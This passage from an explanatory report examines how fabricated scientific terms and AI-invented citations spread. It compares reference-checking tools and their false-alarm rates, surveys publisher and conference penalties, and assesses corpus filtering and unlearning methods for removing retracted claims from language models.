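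The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% for a model with no such training. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they adjusted all of a student's internal numbers instead of training a small add-on called LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they adjusted all the numbers, but in a much smaller model.

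In all of these experiments, the student already knew the names involved. The numbers only made it more likely to mention cats or wolves. To pass on bixonimania in this way, a list of numbers would have to convey an unfamiliar word and its connection with eyelids and blue light. That is far more information than a preference for one animal over another, and nobody seems to have shown that it is possible.

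Subliminal learning is a more plausible explanation for a shared habit. If a teacher model tends to call its fictional experts Elena Vasquez, a student model built on the same base model might develop the same tendency, even if the developer deleted every mention of that name from the training text. The effect should be very weak on the open web, where text from many models is mixed together and people rewrite much of it.

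## What publishers and model developers can detect and correct

An error takes the least work to fix in the manuscript, before anyone has copied it. Reference lists are the easiest part to check because a program can look up every entry.

### How a reference checker works

CiteVerifier, the program Xu and colleagues built for *GHOSTCITE*, first splits each entry in a reference list into title, authors, year and venue. It then searches for the title, starting with the sources that take the fewest resources to search: its own stored results, a local copy of the computer science database DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the entry again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the search starts over. The program then compares the cited title character by character with the closest one it found, and marks the reference invalid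 if the similarity is 90 or lower out of 100.

Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored that low, compared with 50.3% of those that models wrote on request. But only about 0.03% of the references in the conference papers were invalid, so wrongly flagging even 0.4% of valid ones would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. In the actual audit, people confirmed as invalid only 29% of the references that CiteVerifier had flagged.

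Badalova and Mayr compared five current checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong identifiers, mismatched authors and invented works.

| Checker | Problems found (of 33) | Problems missed | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
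| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. It searches only three databases, all strongest in computing. HalRef is designed for the page layout of ACL conference papers, which may explain some of its 53 false alarms. One of the three documents contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change with other documents.

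A third of the references in this test had problems, far more than in ordinary papers. Suppose instead that 0.39% of references are invented, the estimate of Zhao and colleagues for arXiv in August 2025. Hallucinator, which did fairly well on both counts, would still find 88% of the inventions and flag 39% of the sound references. The share of its flags that point to an invention would be

(0.0039 × 0.88) / (0.0039 × 0.88 + 0.9961 × 0.39) ≈ 0.009

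or less than one in a hundred. No editor could work from such a list.

Much of the difficulty in checking references comes from extracting them from PDFs, which also produced the 17% figure that İlter later withdrew. In the corrected audit, which used the authors' source files, software automatically confirmed 93.1% of 9,281 references. It left 326 for closer inspection, about 25 for each of the 13 fabrications. Publishers could also avoid PDF extraction by requiring authors to submit references as structured data, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

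A high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker on the website AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 references from NeurIPS papers that had been confirmed as fabricated. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

### What a flag means

A search can fail because no database lists the work or because a database did not respond. DBLP, for example, rejected İlter's automated requests. If a program records both cases as "not found", a failed request is counted as evidence against an author.

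İlter labelled a reference "not found" only if every search had finished without returning a reasonably similar title, and "not checked" if a search had failed or the entry was too short to look up. After a second round of searches, 138 references were "not found" and 23 were "not checked". Seven of the 138 were fabricated, and none of the 23 were. So even under this strict definition, only about one in twenty "not found" references was fabricated. Most of the other "not found" references were web pages, reports and theses, or real papers that the searches had missed. The checker used by ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, similarly flagged real works whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

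A publisher that investigates only the references its software cannot find can miss fabricated ones. Eight of İlter's 13 fabrications first came up as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

A reference can also exist without supporting the sentence that cites it. Tay tested 100 references from research assistants such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, which search for papers before they answer. These tools almost never invented a reference, because ordinary code checks each citation against the papers that the search found. The remaining errors were small mistakes in the index and real papers that did not support the claim. A checker that only confirms that a paper exists would miss the second kind.

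Even checking that a cited source supports the claim is not enough to catch fabricated terms. Banchhor and colleagues cited the bixonimania preprint correctly, the preprint existed, and it did link the disease to blue light. To catch the error, someone had to read the preprint and notice that it was a joke.

### Who does the checking

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, many authors and most reviewers admitted that they do not check references properly. Of the 94 respondents, 86 said authors are mainly responsible for accurate references, and only two said publishers are. But 70 considered peer review ineffective at catching reference errors, and 66 strongly supported automatic checks at submission. Among those who came across a suspicious reference, 44% checked it privately or ignored it, so later readers had to check it themselves.

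The reference managers that authors already use, such as Zotero and EndNote, do little to catch invented references. They store whatever details a user enters, as Abbonato (2026) points out in *CheckIfExist*, so an invented reference looks like any other in the library.

Running a checker is cheap compared with finding people to read its flags. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents a paper in one of their scans. At that price, arXiv could have scanned all 40,363 of its September 2026 submissions for about $1,600.

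### Bans and rejections

arXiv's written policy makes every author responsible for incorrect references, whatever tool produced them. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty on the social network X, as 404 Media reported. Authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. An invented reference counts, and so does a leftover comment from the chatbot. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

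Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can apply for reinstatement after a year, but that some must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times. He said all co-authors who agreed to be on the paper normally share the blame. For a physics collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration find and discipline the person who posted the paper.

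Enforcement is the weak point. arXiv has a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says such tools have a "short useful lifetime" because models and authors both adapt. Gault (2026) reports that submissions doubled in two years and that since October 2026 each author may submit only two papers a month. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) says fewer than 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 papers a day, and quotes Dietterich as saying that screening with language models is still far from deployment. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) found that research integrity experts favoured the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

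Conferences can check more closely because they have deadlines and committees. ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. For its 2026 conference, at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references but let authors appeal.

ACL went further and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, because its final check had found invented references in them. Senior reviewers confirmed the software's findings before ACL rejected the papers. ACL's executive later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

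Two related conferences also threaten to penalize authors. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 warns that the conference may reject papers with "hallucinated citations" and declare all of their authors ineligible. EACL will use GPTZero's software to check every reference in every paper submitted for 2027, and committee members will verify the flagged ones. Its rule covers "any unverifiable reference", which is broader than ACL's. Among 9,012 references, İlter found 19 to real works that the databases did not list. At that rate, roughly one in ten papers with 50 references would cite at least one such work, and their authors would depend on a committee member to find it.

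In a statement, the NeurIPS board seemed much less sure what to do about the papers with invented references that the conference had accepted in 2025. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastic post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the statement.

Large publishers have mostly addressed the use of AI in general. *Nature*, *Science* and IEEE require authors to disclose it, according to Xu and colleagues. The disclosure shows an editor that the author used a chatbot, but not whether the references exist.

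These rules have kept out more than 100 papers at ACL. EMNLP rejected 258 papers over their references in 2026, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells writing software. Whether the rules deter anyone is unclear. ACL's reviewers had already caught papers with the same offence earlier in the process, and those papers were rejected, but more than 100 others still reached the final check. EMNLP's higher number came later in the same year, though the two conferences differ in size and may have counted differently.

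The effect of arXiv's ban would be fairly easy to measure by extending the monthly series by Zhao and colleagues past May 2026. If the rate fell on arXiv but not on bioRxiv, the ban would be a likely reason. However, the papers could also have gone elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, the founder of an AI peer-review company, expects this to happen to the papers arXiv turns away.

### Why corrections do not reach the copies

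A publisher issues a correction as a separate document, attaches it to the article on its own website and may replace the article there. The publisher cannot change the PDF on a reader's computer, the version in a university repository or the sentence that another author has already copied. When Elsevier corrected the cellulose review, the other papers with "vegetative electron microscopy" stayed as they were. Each paper's publisher has to notice the problem and decide what to do about it.

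The bixonimania papers show how loosely decisions to retract a paper and withdraw a preprint are connected. *Cureus* retracted the paper that cited the preprint 11 days before the preprint server withdrew the preprint. An author who had saved either one before its retraction or withdrawal would have no reason to check it again and could go on citing it in good faith.

Models also have difficulty recognizing retracted articles. Thelwall tested three models, which took most retracted articles to be sound, and concludes that models can hardly tell the difference unless they check online. The models rarely labeled a sound article as retracted, so a chatbot's statement that an article has been retracted deserves some attention, but the lack of such a statement is very little evidence that the article is sound.

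Research assistants that search for papers could look up the status of each one before using it. This works only if publishers record their retractions properly, and some don't. A check that reports only whether a paper has been retracted would also miss corrections. The nanoparticle article that was corrected to replace "vegetative" with "scanning" has not been retracted, so an assistant working from an old copy would get no warning.

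### Cleaning the training corpus

Developers can remove a false term before training by deleting every document that contains it, as C4's creators did with "lorem ipsum". For "vegetative electron microscopy", this would delete the 22 papers and the misread scans, but almost no legitimate science. Tortured phrases are harder to remove, because a filter for "brain organization" would also delete thousands of legitimate papers about brains. Developers could avoid most of those deletions by removing only the papers on the Problematic Paper Screener's public list. Even if Dolma 3 contained all of the roughly 26,000 listed papers, they would make up about one in 4,000 of its PDFs.

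The main objection to filtering out a nonsense phrase is that the filter also deletes the articles that expose it. This loss is serious because a model trained on the filtered corpus learns nothing about the phrase, and Omar and colleagues found that models given an invented medical term usually treat it as real.

Developers who filter training data for a fabricated phrase can keep any document in which it appears near words like "nonsense" or "retracted". A few papers that use the phrase in earnest would slip through, but if only a few dozen documents contain it, someone can read them all. Developers could also keep every document intact but not train the model to predict the phrase itself. The model would still learn what follows the phrase, including "does not exist". This would also preserve the rest of a paper that may be sound apart from one bad term. The method would need testing,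 because the model would also learn what usually follows the phrase in papers that treat it as a real technique.

Developers can exclude retracted papers without a list of phrases by comparing the corpus with a database of retractions, as Gracia did for peS2o. They again lose little by doing so, though some papers retracted for faulty peer review contain accurate text. But this filter misses most of the papers on the screener's list, because publishers have retracted only about a third of them. It also misses two of the best-known papers with "vegetative electron microscopy", which publishers corrected rather than retracted. The bixonimania preprint and the *Cureus* paper were still in good standing at the end of 2025, so a developer who assembled a corpus then and excluded every retracted paper would have kept them.

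Removing text from the training data can work when it is thorough, as the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues showed. But that experiment dealt with true facts rather than fabricated terms, and it removed nearly a third of the corpus.

A developer could also keep the faulty papers and label each one at the top with its source, date and any retraction, so that no text is discarded. But the model would need many examples to learn that text below a retraction notice is less reliable, and copies on other websites may lack the identifier a program needs to label them. A term that appears in one labelled paper and twenty unlabelled ones would still look like an accepted term.

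The opposite approach is to add corrective documents, which state that the term is false. The closest experiments implanted false facts, usually with about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents per fact. Nothing suggests that a true statement would be harder to implant, and an obscure term with no competing text might need far fewer documents. At 20 million tokens each, though, covering the screener's 8,000 phrases would take 160 billion tokens, three times what Dolma 3 draws from arXiv. The documents would also expose a model thousands of times to each phrase, which it might never have learned otherwise. Like a warning in the prompt, they could lead a model to doubt rare but real terms.

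None of these experiments used a fabricated term from the scientific literature, and none of the remedies would stop a model from inventing the same term again.

### Making a trained model forget

After training, a developer who doesn't want to start again has to change the model itself. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove something the model knows. One of their datasets has 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained each model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the model had lost the claims themselves, it should do badly on both sets.

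The simpler of the two main methods, gradient difference, adjusts the model to minimise

(average log P of the answers to forget) − λ × (average log P of the answers to keep)

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Training therefore makes the unwanted answers less likely and the others more likely, and λ sets the balance. The second method, negative preference optimisation, also trains on answers to keep. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers, with a general knowledge exam in the last column:

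| Model | Questions used for forgetting | Reworded questions | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| After gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| After negative preference optimisation | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| After gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| After negative preference optimisation | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

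Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions it had trained on, but lowered its score on the reworded questions by only six points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the claim largely intact. In the last row, Llama failed the reworded questions too, but the result is closer to damage than to correction. Llama also lost nearly 14 points on the general exam and did much worse on claims from other papers that it was supposed to keep.

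The high initial scores may overstate how much OLMo had learned from the retracted paper. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, and the researchers kept only claims on which OLMo had given enough valid answers. Some answers may be easy to guess from general knowledge, in which case the model had not necessarily learned them from the paper and had less to forget.

Paul and colleagues mentioned bixonimania as a reason for their work but did not test it. A made-up name might be easier to suppress than a scientific claim because it can be written in fewer ways. But if all knowledge of bixonimania were removed from a model, the model could not warn a patient who asked about it.
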